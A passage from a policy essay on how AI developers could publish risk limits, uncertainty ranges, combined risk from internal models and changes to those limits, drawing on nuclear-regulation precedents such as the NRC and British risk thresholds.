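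| Later changes | The old and new terms, the date and the reason, before the change takes effect | Minutes and the test results known at the time, with an auditor | Outsiders can object, and the auditor can see whether a bad result prompted the change |

The company should keep some material internal, such as rough drafts, passwords and the names of dissenters who want to remain anonymous. An embedded evaluator may still come across some of it, but the company has no reason to circulate it.

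The rationale should say whether the company considers one large accident worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving slightly more weight to large accidents, through a coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this coefficient makes one accident with 1,000 deaths count about four times as much as 1,000 accidents with one death each. People can disagree about such a coefficient without knowing anything secret about reactors or AI systems.

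The most debatable entry is the public risk estimate. A reader can use the remaining risk and the reduction achieved to work out how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, which might make it more attractive to thieves. The Forum warns against drawing attention to models that produce dangerous information and have weak safeguards. A developer in that position should withhold the figures until it has fixed the weakness, and have an evaluator confirm that a fix is under way. If it can't fix the weakness, it should restrict access to the model.

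Reporting dissent also requires care. In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a report in which three of eight safety staff dispute the risk rating. The company summarises each objection, discloses a two-to-one vote by an outside panel, and explains why its executives kept the rating but added monitoring. This is far more informative than saying that staff held "a range of views". In a team of three, though, the same detail could identify the dissenter to colleagues and future employers. A small team could publish the subject of the disagreement without the numbers and let an evaluator confirm that the summary is fair.

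### A model used only inside the company

The developer might train a more capable model and use it only for its own research. The model could still harm outsiders, but if the developer published the test results, rivals would learn that the model exists and what it can do.

The proposals treat this case very differently. STREAM covers the reports companies publish when they deploy a model, so it may not apply until much later. Kolt and colleagues would have the company tell the government about the model before training, but give the public no account of it. Partnership on AI covers every stage of AI, including development, but only at the level of the whole company. In California, a large developer must send officials a confidential summary of the risks, though not necessarily its limit.

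The developer can publish its limit here without revealing anything about the new model, as long as the limit covers all its models, released or not. It should share the risk estimate and test results confidentially with the government and an evaluator before it starts using the model widely. In its next regular report, it could publish a single figure for the combined risk from all its models.

A combined figure is better than one for each model because the risks add up. Suppose the released model carries a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 and the internal model 1 in 25,000. If the risks are separate, the total is about 1 in 11,000, just within the limit. If the developer replaces the internal model with one whose risk is 1 in 12,500, the total rises to about 1 in 7,700, which is over the limit.

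Rivals might guess from a jump in the total that the developer has a powerful new model. If their guessing this would do serious damage, the developer could delay publishing the total by a few months. Meanwhile, the evaluator could announce whether the developer was within its published limit.

### An estimate whose range includes the limit

Suppose the developer's best estimate of a model's risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, half the developer's limit, but the 90% range runs from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. The executives want to announce that the model is within the company's tolerance.

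Whether they can do so honestly depends on which statistic they compare with the limit, a detail few people would think to publish. The best estimate here is a median, so the true risk is equally likely to be above or below it. The NRC compares its core-damage goal with the mean, which gives more weight to the small chance that the risk is much higher than expected. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1 in 7,500, which is over the limit. If the developer has promised to be 95% sure of meeting its limit, it must use the top of the range, which is five times the limit.

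| Rule | Figure to compare with 1 in 10,000 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The median must be below the limit | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| The mean must be below the limit | About 1 in 7,500 | No |
| The developer must be 95% sure | 1 in 2,000 | No |

The developer should therefore publish the rule with the limit, and the range with the estimate. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, requires a measure of uncertainty for test scores but not for the final risk estimate. A report could therefore meet the standard by giving a score of 47%, accurate to within 5 points, without disclosing that the risk the company infers from it is uncertain by a factor of 100. Under the Forum's tiers, the developer might share the range only with trusted contacts, as part of its detailed interpretation of the results.

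A developer that has promised to be 95% sure the risk is below its limit can strengthen its safeguards. These safeguards now cut the risk 400-fold, from 0.02 attacks a year to 0.00005. To bring the top of the range below the limit, they would need to cut it 2,000-fold, blocking 99.95% of the added risk, assuming the range shrinks in proportion.

If the developer's main uncertainty is the number of attackers, it could also ask a security service for a narrower range in confidence. It could then publish the new risk estimate without revealing that range. Officials could confirm publicly that they had supplied the range, so that readers would not have to take the company's word for it.

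British nuclear regulators use two risk thresholds, so their decisions don't all have to be a simple yes or no. According to Koessler and colleagues, they consider an individual member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could also publish two figures and say in advance what it would do when an estimate fell between them, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers. It would still need a rule for estimates whose uncertainty range includes the upper figure.

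### A limit loosened just before a release

In the last case, the safeguards again leave a risk of 1 in 5,000. A week before the release, the executives raise the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. They say they have reconsidered the model's benefits to medicine, which may be true.

Most of the proposals would let this change pass with little public notice. The Forum's general risk level might be "low" both before and after. Investors might learn of the change in an annual report, months after the release. STREAM does better, because a company that registered in advance how it would interpret its results must acknowledge any change in that interpretation. But McCaslin and colleagues don't ask for a limit on risk, so a company could follow their standard without registering one.

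Regulators who loosen a rule usually have to announce the change before it takes effect. In July 2026, the NRC proposed to drop the principle that nuclear operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that the public had 45 days to comment. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that people would receive more radiation so that the industry could save money. The NRC's chairman replied that the agency was clarifying its rules, not lowering its safety standards.

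Such comments sometimes lead to changes. The NRC received 158 comments on its draft licensing rule for advanced reactors, and the final version contained a revised proposal on health objectives, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

The radiation proposal also shows why a company should announce changes to its risk tolerance even when the number stays the same. The NRC left its dose limits unchanged but removed a duty to do better than them. An AI developer could similarly keep its limit at 1 in 10,000 but stop counting internal models, or switch from the mean to the median. The developer would then be accepting more risk under the same published figure.

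The developer doesn't have to hold the model back for the full 45 days, which would be a long time in a market where rivals release models every few weeks. It could release the model under the old limit by halving the remaining risk, for example by restricting the riskiest biology features to verified laboratories, and lift the restriction once the notice period ended. Alternatively, the developer could apply a looser limit only to models it has not yet begun to test. The executives could still change their minds about how much risk is worthwhile, but not in order to release a model that had just failed.

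An auditor should also check whether the stated reason could justify changing the limit. New evidence about a model's benefits might, but new evidence about the danger does not, because it belongs in the risk estimate. Suppose the executives had instead learned from a security service that there were only 10 would-be attackers. The remaining risk would then be 1 in 10,000, equal to the old limit, and they could release the model without loosening the limit.
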